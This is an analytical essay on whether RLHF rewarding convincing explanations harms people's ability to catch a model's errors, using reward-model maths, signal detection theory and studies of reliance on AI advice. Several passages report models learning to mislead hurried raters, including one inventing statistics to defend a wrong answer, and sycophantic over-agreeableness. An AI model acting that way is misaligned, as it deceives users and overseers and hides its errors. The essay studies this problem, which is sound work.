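# Whether rewarding convincing explanations is harmless when models are usually right

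## What it means to reward a convincing explanation

Approval training means training an AI model to produce responses that people, or AI models standing in for them, approve of. It is a standard stage in building a chat assistant, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Assistants usually explain their answers, so the person or model giving approval makes a single judgment of the answer and explanation together. People disagree about the effect of this when the answers are mostly correct. Some think better explanations mainly help people accept correct answers, while others think they remove the signs that help people notice wrong ones.

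### From a verdict to a habit

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can continue any text and train it on worked examples to respond to questions. Next, the model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best one. From many such comparisons, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict, as a single number, how much raters would like any response. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

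The reward model's training comes down to one expression. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y₁ for the response the rater chose and y₂ for the one the rater rejected. Training makes this quantity as small as it can:

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Correctness has no term of its own. It influences the score only where raters noticed it and preferred it. (In the last step developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which limits how hard the assistant can exploit quirks in the score.)

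So the reward depends on the explanation from the start, though nobody intended this, because the score covers the whole response. The chosen response need not be right. As Lambert points out, it only has to be preferred to the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong. Suppose a model is right nine times in ten and, for simplicity, that its two attempts at a question succeed or fail independently. Both answers are right in 81% of comparisons and both are wrong in 1%, so only the remaining 18% can teach the reward model anything about correctness. In all the others, the rater is choosing between explanations or styles, and the reward model will apply whatever preferences it learns there to wrong answers too.

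*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three easily confused quantities: whether the output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what the reward model predicts. People in a hurry overlook subtle errors and tend to approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model that imitates their judgments inherits these biases, and the assistant is then rewarded for exploiting them.

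Tone is the easiest bias to measure. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models the same answers worded two ways, either flatly ("The answer is…") or with an opening admission of doubt. A sensible scorer would rank the flat right answer first, then the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the flat wrong answer. All five models scored flat wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it out fell by 22.6% on average.

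Raters can also prefer hedging to confidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyzes a widely used set of comparisons rated by an AI model, GPT-4V. Among responses of similar length, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. Approval training therefore reinforces whichever manner its raters prefer, whether confident or hedged.

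Developers also seldom reward approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things that the company's training rewards, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check the result and reward correct results directly. The worry about explanations is greatest where no such check exists.

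### Three meanings of "convincing"

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether she can end her lease early, and the assistant wrongly tells her that she can, on two months' notice. The lease gives that right only to the landlord. The assistant could give three different explanations for its answer, and a hurried rater might find any of them convincing.

- **Easy to check.** "Clause 14 reads: 'The landlord may end this agreement by giving two months' notice.'" The explanation supports the wrong answer and exposes it at the same time, because anyone who reads the quoted line can see whose right it is.
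- **Well argued.** "Clause 14 lets the agreement end on two months' notice. Notice clauses of this kind bind both sides. You are one of the sides, so you can use it." The steps follow from one another, and the second is false. To catch it the tenant has to know something about leases or open the document.
- **Merely assured or fluent.** "Yes, absolutely. The lease is very clear on this, so you can hand in your notice without worrying." There are no grounds here at all, only tone.

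Rewarding the first kind of explanation would be close to rewarding honesty. But the reward model receives raters' verdicts but not their reasons, so it can separate the three kinds only if raters do, and raters do so only if they check. An explanation can also look checkable when it isn't. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the assistant invented economic statistics to defend a wrong answer, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

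Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI judges to accept or reject answers to questions about images. They held each answer fixed and varied only the explanation. A plain justification lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points. Explanations written with 41 deliberate persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5, and the more rhetorical techniques worked no better than the restrained ones. Text that looked like an explanation but had no content made the judges slightly stricter. For these judges, at least, ordinary argument that fitted the answer was misleading and added rhetoric didn't make it more so, though people may respond differently.

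### Raters and users

A rater's judgement of an output is used to train the model, while a user reads the finished model's answer and decides whether to act on it. The rater typically follows instructions and loses nothing if the answer about the lease is wrong, but the tenant may lose her deposit.

A habit the model learned from raters reaches users because training changed the model's parameters, and it has no separate manner for people who aren't scoring it. Whether the habit then persuades users depends on how far they overlook the same things the raters did. Lambert says the whole enterprise assumes that rewards measured among raters in a controlled setting mirror what later users want, and he lists the transfer from professional raters to users as an open question in the field. If raters and users both skip the source document because they are short of time, an explanation tuned to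 the raters will also suit the users. A user who does open the document is much harder to fool in this way.

Sometimes the users are also the raters. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, then withdrew the resulting update within days because the model had become too agreeable. In other cases an AI model does the rating. This is cheap at scale, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as its drawback that it inherits the judge's biases.

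The information a rater has matters as much as who the rater is. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the assistant's argument, but not the story the question was about. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that a scorer without the story can reward only how persuasive an argument sounds. They regard the missing story as a bug that no careful developer would leave in place. The original team told them that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, and both views can be right about different raters.

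### The two views

The case for rewarding convincing explanations is that a correct answer does no good if nobody accepts it. People turn down correct advice because it is curt, badly ordered or short of reasons, and training on raters' preferences corrects exactly those faults. If nine answers in ten are right, most of the explanations it improves will be for right answers. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, judges rejected 23.3% of correct answers that came with no explanation and 12.6% of the same answers with a plain one. Extra trust in wrong answers does some harm, on this view, but not much, because few answers are wrong. A clear explanation also gives the reader something to check.

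The unfavourable view is that rewarding convincing explanations makes mistakes harder to catch. Few users can verify an answer independently, so they rely on signs of error such as a hedge, a gap in the reasoning, or a contradiction. Raters dislike these features wherever they occur. A model that learns to remove them does not become more accurate by doing so, and its remaining mistakes look like everything else it writes. DeVilling (2025) makes this case in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that raters mark down admissions of uncertainty, so models learn to "perform knowledge without possessing it", and that such a system gives them no independent incentive to be truthful. That last claim goes too far, since raters notice many errors and developers often reward correctness separately. The paper also relies on argument and reports no new measurements.

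Hedges help users more when they are placed accurately. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers placed hedges on exactly those statements of an AI partner that were wrong. Acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. When the system placed hedges by its own estimate of its uncertainty, 13 of 42 landed on correct statements and the benefit largely disappeared. Models left to themselves also leave most of their errors unhedged. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Someone who thinks rewarding convincing explanations is harmless could argue that training has little to destroy here, but even a weak signal may be the only one a user has.

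### What "harmless" would have to mean

A model's accuracy, p, is the share of its answers that are correct. People accept a share h of the correct answers and a share f of the incorrect ones. Discrimination is how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Willingness to accept is their general readiness to accept an answer, correct or not, and greater willingness raises both h and f.

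Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with a written explanation, and 900 of the answers are right. "Harmless" could mean that people make no worse decisions overall, or that they keep their ability to catch the 100 errors. People can lose some of that ability even if their decisions are no worse overall.

Cai and colleagues' averages show how. Without explanations their judges accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones. With plain explanations the figures were 87.4% and 70.3%. If those rates held for the thousand answers, acceptances of right answers would rise from about 690 to about 787, and the number of errors caught would fall from about 42 to about 30. Correct verdicts of both kinds together would go up, from roughly 730 to roughly 815. In the experiment itself, where slightly more than half of the answers were wrong, the same behaviour made overall accuracy fall a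 little, from 58.3% to under 57%. The judges are no better or worse in one case than in the other. Only the mix of answers has changed. (The rates might well differ on a set of easier questions, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

Counting verdicts also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are. The number of extra correct acceptances needed to offset one extra wrong acceptance depends on the benefit of each correct one and the harm of the wrong one.

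The second meaning hides a distinction too. People may catch fewer errors because they have become readier to say yes, or because right and wrong answers have become harder to tell apart. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two:

discrimination: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

criterion: c = −½ [ z(h) + z(f) ]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and a lower c means that a judge is more willing to accept. Across the 14 judges, plain explanations lowered c by 0.39 on average, while d′ hardly changed. The judges became more lenient but remained about as discerning as before. Leniency is in principle reversible, because a user who learns that they are accepting errors can demand more before they accept. But if training has removed the differences between right and wrong explanations, a stricter user rejects more of both and is no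 better at telling them apart.

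## A calculation that compares the gain with the harm

Suppose approval training makes explanations more convincing, and people then accept more answers, both right and wrong. Whether this helps them overall depends on how often the model is right, how much the acceptance rate rises for right answers and for wrong ones, and how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one.

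### The break-even ratio

As before, p is the model's accuracy, and h and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. After training, h rises by Δh and f rises by Δf. Compared with rejecting an answer, accepting it brings a benefit b if it is right and does harm k if it is wrong. The stakes ratio is k/b.

A share p of the answers are right, and people now accept an extra Δh of those, so the average gain per answer is pΔh · b. By the same reasoning the average harm is (1 − p)Δf · k. Training pays when

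pΔh · b > (1 − p)Δf · k

Dividing both sides by b and by (1 − p)Δf gives

k / b < pΔh / ((1 − p)Δf)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. Provost and Fawcett derived the same relation in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* to choose between classifiers, such as fraud detectors, when nobody knows exactly how much harm a mistake does. They plot each classifier as a point, with f on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical axis. Two points are equally good when the line joining them has a slope equal to the stakes ratio times (1 − p)/p.

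In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. Before training, people accept 720 of the right answers and 40 of the 100 wrong ones, so h is 0.80 and f is 0.40. After training, they accept 855 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so h is 0.95 and f is 0.90. They now accept 135 more right answers and 50 more wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. The training has therefore helped if accepting a wrong answer does less than 2.7 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, and hurt if it does more.

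The break-even ratio rises steeply with accuracy. It equals Δh/Δf, which is 0.3 in the example, times the odds that an answer is right. Those odds are 4 to 1 at 80% accuracy, 19 to 1 at 95% and 99 to 1 at 99%, so with the same Δh and Δf the break-even ratios are 1.2, 5.7 and 29.7. This arithmetic is the basis for the intuition that a model which is usually right can safely be persuasive. But it assumes that Δh and Δf stay the same as accuracy rises, and when users already accept nearly everything, little gain is possible.

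Stakes ratios vary at least as much. The tenant in the lease example might save an hour worth $30 by accepting a right answer and lose a $1,500 deposit by accepting a wrong one, which is a ratio of 50. Someone choosing between two synonyms has a ratio near 1, so the same training can help that person and harm the tenant.

Measured changes can look more favorable than the invented ones. Cai and colleagues measured rises in their AI judges of 10.7 percentage points for right answers and 12.7 for wrong ones, which give a break-even ratio of about 7.6 at 90% accuracy. But their experiment compared explanations with no explanations, whereas approval training replaces one kind of explanation with another.

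### How much of the harm is lost discrimination

Signal detection theory can divide the 50 extra wrong acceptances between greater willingness to accept and lost discrimination.

The theory assumes that each answer, with its explanation, leaves the reader with some impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so a plot of them shows two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The reader accepts everything above some cutoff. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the reader leans towards accepting.

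In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) shows why the distinction matters with two imaginary people taking a memory test. One recognizes 84% of the faces they have seen before and mistakes 16% of the new ones for familiar faces. The other has rates of 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2.0. The second person gets fewer answers right overall, 74% against 84%, because they say yes more easily, not because their memory is worse. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using the same analysis to study how people detect faulty AI outputs.

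In the running example, d′ is about 1.09 and c is about −0.29 before training. If discrimination (d′) had stayed at 1.09, people could have raised h to 0.95 only by lowering their cutoff, which would have raised f to about 0.71. So about 31 of the 50 extra wrong acceptances come from greater willingness to accept. The other 19, which raise f from 0.71 to 0.90, come from the fall in d′ to about 0.36, and only these reflect the removal of signs of error.

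The 31 come with a benefit, since they are the price of accepting 135 more right answers. On their own they would give a break-even ratio of about 4.4. The 19 bring nothing in return, and they pull the ratio down to 2.7. (The division depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If discrimination falls first, while h is still 0.80, lost discrimination accounts for 28 of the 50 and willingness for 22. Fixing the number of accepted right answers at 855 is the more useful order here, because it isolates the errors that buy nothing.)

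The loss shows most clearly if users later become stricter. Suppose they accept fewer answers until they are again accepting only 40 wrong ones. With a d′ of 0.36, they would accept only about 490 right answers, compared with the 720 they accepted originally and would accept again with their old discrimination.

These figures assume that the two bell curves have the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that yes-or-no responses alone cannot test this assumption. Testing it requires graded ratings of confidence. If the widths differ, d′ can change when only the cutoff has moved. In the example, if impressions of right answers were 1.25 times as spread out as impressions of wrong ones, greater willingness alone would raise f to about 0.77 instead of 0.71. Willingness would explain the whole rise to 0.90 only if impressions of right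 answers were about 1.9 times as spread out, so a modest difference in width would change willingness's share of the rise but would not make it account for all of it.

The larger problem is a shortage of data. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle false output from chatbots and similar systems. Only one of the 18 studies it tabulates reports people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones separately from their willingness to accept answers. The review also concludes that explanations alone can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. That pattern is the hardest to interpret when a study doesn't separate the two outcomes.

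### Accepting everything

People who think convincing explanations are harmless can make a bolder argument than the one about break-even ratios. In the example, people rejected 240 answers, 180 of which were right. If they had accepted every answer, they would have gained those 180 right answers along with 60 wrong ones. Accepting everything is worth it whenever the stakes ratio is below 3. On this argument, it doesn't matter much if training removes the signs of error, because at low stakes, acting on those signs made people worse off.

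A sign of error can be real and still not be worth acting on. A user should accept an answer whenever the odds that it is right are higher than the stakes ratio. With a model that is right 90% of the time, those odds start at 9 to 1. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedges were about 2.2 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones. If the same held here, seeing a hedge would cut the odds to about 4 to 1. A user whose stakes ratio is 1 or 3 should accept the answer with or without the hedge, so losing the hedge does that user no harm.

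The same reasoning suggests that the people in the example were too strict for most everyday purposes. With a d′ of 1.09, their original cutoff is best for a stakes ratio of about 6.5. At a ratio of 1, they would reject only about a dozen of the thousand answers if they used the best cutoff. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) treats over-reliance as a cutoff that is too lenient for the stakes. By the same standard, moving a cutoff towards acceptance is an improvement when it is too strict.

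Evidence suggests that real people are too strict in this sense. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets of decisions people made with AI advice, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. People's own judgment conflicted with right advice in 21% of all cases and with wrong advice in 13%. They adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the conflicts where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. If they had always adopted the AI's answer, they would have gained roughly 14 correct decisions per hundred cases and lost roughly 10. That is a small improvement if all mistakes count equally, but the break-even ratio is only about 1.3, so it would become a net loss if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

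Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar in an experiment on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements were true or false after seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to follow it. With GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the rest to people. The researchers then estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, the best combination of human and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. For that model and task, accepting every AI verdict is close to the best policy. However, the study measured the share of correct verdicts, so calling a false statement true counted the same as calling a true one false, whatever the consequences.

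This is a strong case for accepting more answers, but a comparison of the three policies shows that it is a much weaker case for training that makes explanations more convincing. The last four columns give the net value of the thousand answers, adding 1 for each accepted right answer and subtracting the stakes ratio for each accepted wrong one.

| Policy | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 |
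|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 720 | 40 | 680 | 600 | 520 | 320 |
| After training | 855 | 90 | 765 | 585 | 405 | −45 |
| Accept everything | 900 | 100 | 800 | 600 | 400 | −100 |

The trained explanations are never the best choice. Below a ratio of 3, accepting everything is best, and above 3, people's original judgment is best. On the graph used in Provost and Fawcett's method, the trained point lies below the straight line from the original point to the corner where people accept everything, and a point below such a line can't be the best choice at any stakes ratio. For example, if people used their original judgment on a random sixth of the answers and accepted all the rest, they would accept 90 wrong answers, the same number as after training, but 870 right ones instead of 855.

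So if the stakes are low enough for the training to help, telling people that they can stop filtering would help more. A defender of the training can reply that people don't do what they are told and may be persuaded only by a convincing explanation. The low uptake of good advice in Berger and colleagues' data supports the first of these claims.

That reply is fair only where the stakes are low. There are also alternatives to explanations that don't involve persuading anyone. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice, settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. The same calculation gives a break-even ratio of about 1.8 for switching to this arrangement.

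Before the training, people in the example accepted 720 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so the assistant was better than no assistant at any stakes ratio up to 18. The training lowered that limit to 9.5. At ratios between 9.5 and 18, it therefore turned a useful assistant into one that people would do better to ignore.

### What the calculation assumes

The largest simplification is in how the calculation treats rejected answers. People who reject an answer usually do something else, such as rely on their own judgment, and the quality of that fallback determines how much is at stake. Suppose the fallback is right with probability q, whether or not the model is right, and a mistake does the same harm whether it comes from the model or the fallback. Accepting a right answer then helps only when the fallback would have been wrong, and accepting a wrong one hurts only when the fallback would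 have been right, so the stakes ratio becomes q/(1 − q). Berger and colleagues' formula for the accuracy of people with AI advice leads to the same condition, although their h and f cover only cases of disagreement.

Two of their data sets show how much this matters. When people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, they were right 51% of the time on their own, which gives a stakes ratio of about 1. When they judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 7. The AI's accuracy was similar, at 87% and 84%. With the Δh and Δf of the running example, the break-even ratios would be 2.0 and 1.6, so the training would help with the hotel reviews and hurt with the book reviews. A fallback can also fail on the same questions as the model. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person in Berger and colleagues' arrangement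 rejected its answer only 47% of the time. Accepting the AI's errors therefore does less harm, since the alternative was often no better.

The formula also assumes that training leaves accuracy, p, unchanged. But raters do catch some errors, so approval training may raise accuracy as well as persuasiveness. At a stakes ratio of 5, the thousand answers were worth 520 before training and 405 after it. If training had also raised accuracy from 90% to about 92%, they would have been worth as much after training as before. An evaluation that measures only persuasiveness could therefore miss an accuracy gain large enough to change the conclusion. A fall in accuracy would likewise count against the training.

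Using a single figure for k assumes that errors are equally likely on low-stakes and high-stakes questions, which may not be true. It also assumes that fifty accepted errors do fifty times the harm of one. If a thousand programmers accept the same insecure code, an attacker who finds the flaw can exploit all of their programs, and the total harm may be far greater than that of a thousand separate errors. The total can also be less than the sum, as when a later step in someone's work catches several errors at once.

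The terms h and f measure only whether people accept an answer, whereas Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being skeptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. The formula treats a tenant who reads clause 14 before accepting the same as one who accepts without reading it. It leaves out the time the second tenant saves, which is a benefit of convincing explanations when the answer is right. It also takes Δf as given, although checking can reduce it.

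Δf can also be negative, because a better explanation can raise h and lower f together, for instance by quoting the clause that settles the question. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this can happen only if the two bell curves overlap less, which means discrimination has improved. If people in the example accepted 855 right answers and only 30 wrong ones, d′ would rise from 1.09 to about 2.17. The training would then be worthwhile at any stakes, so there would be no break-even ratio to calculate.

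## Whether convincing explanations help people use correct answers

How far h and f really move when explanations become more convincing is a question for experiments. The case for rewarding such explanations needs four things to be true:

1. The model's answers are mostly right.
2. People reject many of the right ones.
3. Convincing explanations make people accept more of the right ones.
4. True answers come with more convincing explanations than false ones.

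The first three conditions are enough to make the training worthwhile at low stakes, even if people also become more willing to accept wrong answers. At higher stakes, the training is worthwhile only if correct answers also have better explanations than wrong ones. Otherwise, a reader who responds to explanations gets no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

### How often the model is right

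A model's accuracy depends heavily on who asks the question and how. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested three chatbots from 2024 on ten medical scenarios drafted by doctors. Given the full scenario, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Most of the study's 1,298 UK participants instead discussed a scenario with one of the chatbots in their own words. In those conversations, the chatbots named a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left out details. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the information needed.

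Accuracy also depends on what counts as an answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. So the same chatbots were right about 95%, 69% or 34% of the time, and the 34% figure is the one that matters to a user deciding whether to believe a particular suggestion.

Newer models do better, but a model that is right on average can still be wrong about half of the cases where mistakes are most dangerous. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 92.7% of multiple-choice dermatology questions correctly, but only 77.1% of open-ended questions about cases published after its training. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's health assistant on 60 cases that clinicians had written.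 The assistant recognized classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of the emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For example, it told people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours.

### How many right answers people reject

People often do worse with an AI's help than the AI would have done alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tabulated eight earlier studies with this pattern. In one, people trying to spot deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with an AI that explained its predictions, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In other studies the gap was tiny, such as 74% for people with the AI's help against 75% for the AI alone on a nutrition task.

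In the deceptive-review task, people must have rejected between 14% and 29% of the AI's correct predictions. A review is either deceptive or genuine, so anyone who rejected a correct prediction gave a wrong answer. To end up with 74.6% accuracy, people must have rejected 29% of the correct predictions if they caught all of the AI's mistakes, or 14% if they caught none.

Chanda and colleagues built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook, then had 46 physicians answer questions before and after seeing its advice. In 171 cases, the physician was wrong at first and the assistant was right. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these cases (64.3%) but answered incorrectly again in the other 61. Their rate of switching was still nearly twice the 34% in Berger and colleagues' data.

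The best-known trial with doctors is harder to interpret. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians worked through difficult cases, and graders scored their diagnoses, reasons and next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have received worse answers than GPT-4 produced alone, because they asked whatever they liked, while the researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone over several rounds. The trial therefore doesn't show that physicians scored lower than GPT-4 because they dismissed good advice. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that this explanation is still untested.

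A follow-up suggests that much of the problem was how the physicians used the tool. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, showed 70 clinicians how to paste a whole case into a customized GPT-4, which could then describe where its assessment agreed and disagreed with theirs. Clinicians scored 85% when they consulted it from the start and 82% when they made their own assessment first, against 75% with conventional resources. Neither score differed significantly from the AI's own. The researchers got these results by changing the procedure, without training the model to be more persuasive.

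Some groups readily use correct suggestions. In a 2026 trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a chatbot named the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients' care than those who couldn't.

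Bean and colleagues' users were choosing among several chatbot suggestions rather than deciding whether to accept a single answer, so their results are not a clear case of rejected advice. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one, so users left out about half of the good suggestions. A control group, who mostly used search engines or health websites, did better. Of the conditions the chatbot users listed, 38.7% were correct, barely more than the 34.0% among the chatbots' suggestions, so they would have done almost as well by picking at random. They needed explanations that made the right suggestion stand out, since making every suggestion more convincing would not have helped them choose.

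Efforts to stop people accepting wrong answers can also make them reject more right ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate how many beans were in a jar, with advice from GPT-4o. They tried three ways of making people more careful: a warning to verify the advice, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left out the final answer. In general, people then followed both wrong and right advice less often. Only the warning improved their choices about when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. A defender of convincing explanations can fairly cite the reduced use of right advice as a drawback of making users more suspicious.

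### What an explanation adds

Most of the human experiments on this point compare an explanation with no explanation, as does Cai and colleagues' test of AI judges, so they provide only indirect evidence of what approval training does.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw photographs and specifications of each car and a verdict from GPT-5.1, and half also saw the model's written reasons. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time. People who saw the reasons accepted 74.6% of right verdicts, compared with 69.9% among those who didn't. They also overrode 37.7% of wrong verdicts, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

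Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations improved discrimination by raising acceptance of right verdicts (h) while leaving acceptance of wrong ones (f) unchanged. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong verdicts, and the experiment included only a third as many wrong verdicts as right ones, so a change in f was harder to detect. The measured rates give a break-even ratio of about 6. But the margin of error is also consistent with overriding of wrong verdicts having fallen to roughly 32%, which would give a ratio of about 1.7, or having risen to 44%, in which case explanations would help whatever the stakes.

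People's decisions became more accurate overall, but when the AI is usually right, this can happen even if people get no better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Mishra and colleagues note that earlier researchers called this the blind-adherence paradox.

Another part of the experiment shows that people can be persuaded easily. Besides the AI's overall verdict, some participants saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the two agreed, these participants accepted 80.0% of right advice, compared with 70.8% among people who saw only the overall verdict. They also overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5%. But agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the two verdicts agreed.

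GPT-5.1 was better at judging car prices than the average participant, so agreeing with it more often helped. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for an experiment in which the AI was only about as accurate as the participants. It was right 84% of the time about whether beer and book reviews were positive, and 65% of the time on logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted telling words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer.

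People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve their results further. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less. If that is right, a convincing explanation does less harm when readers already have a good idea of the answer.

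The best evidence that explanations can help without raising f comes from a study of radiologists, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. The step-by-step group accepted 30% of its wrong diagnoses, about the same as the 25% to 31% in the other group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether a diagnosis is correct. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, worked much less well. Radiologists who saw the list accepted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

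The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may partly reflect better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also raised its diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 80%. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, although this also removed the cases where the advice differed most. Radiologists can also compare each step with the scan, as a tenant can look up clause 14 when an assistant quotes it, but most users can't check explanations so easily.

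Evidence that readers can inspect does not always protect them from wrong advice, though. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the cited passages supported the assistant's answer. Among physicians who were wrong at first, 76.9% adopted right advice when at least one passage seemed to support it, compared with 34.0% when none did. But physicians also gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when wrong advice seemed to have support, compared with 2 of 25 when it didn't. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so some physicians may have found a passage supportive because they already found the answer plausible. Across the whole study, physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The advice therefore did more good than harm unless a new mistake did nearly five times as much harm as a correction did good.

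Some of the wrong advice people accept also matches what they would have thought anyway. In a 2026 experiment, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI suggested diagnoses while physicians talked to simulated patients. Its suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those 51 (57%). But when the researchers hid the suggestions, physicians still made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 cases (40%), and the difference could be due to chance. Blaming the AI for every shared mistake therefore overstates the harm it causes.

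### Whether true answers come with better explanations

Convincing explanations sometimes help people use correct answers. For 192 of the questions in Chanda and colleagues' study, three physicians judged whether the cited passages supported the assistant's answer. By majority vote, at least one passage supported the answer for about 85% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones. A reader who is swayed by such support will accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

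Those judges were physicians, however, and the advantage may shrink when readers know less. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians gave clearly different ratings to medical answers from three chatbots, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably with little difference between them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. (With so few raters this is only suggestive. For another chatbot, Gemini, laypeople did put more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate.)

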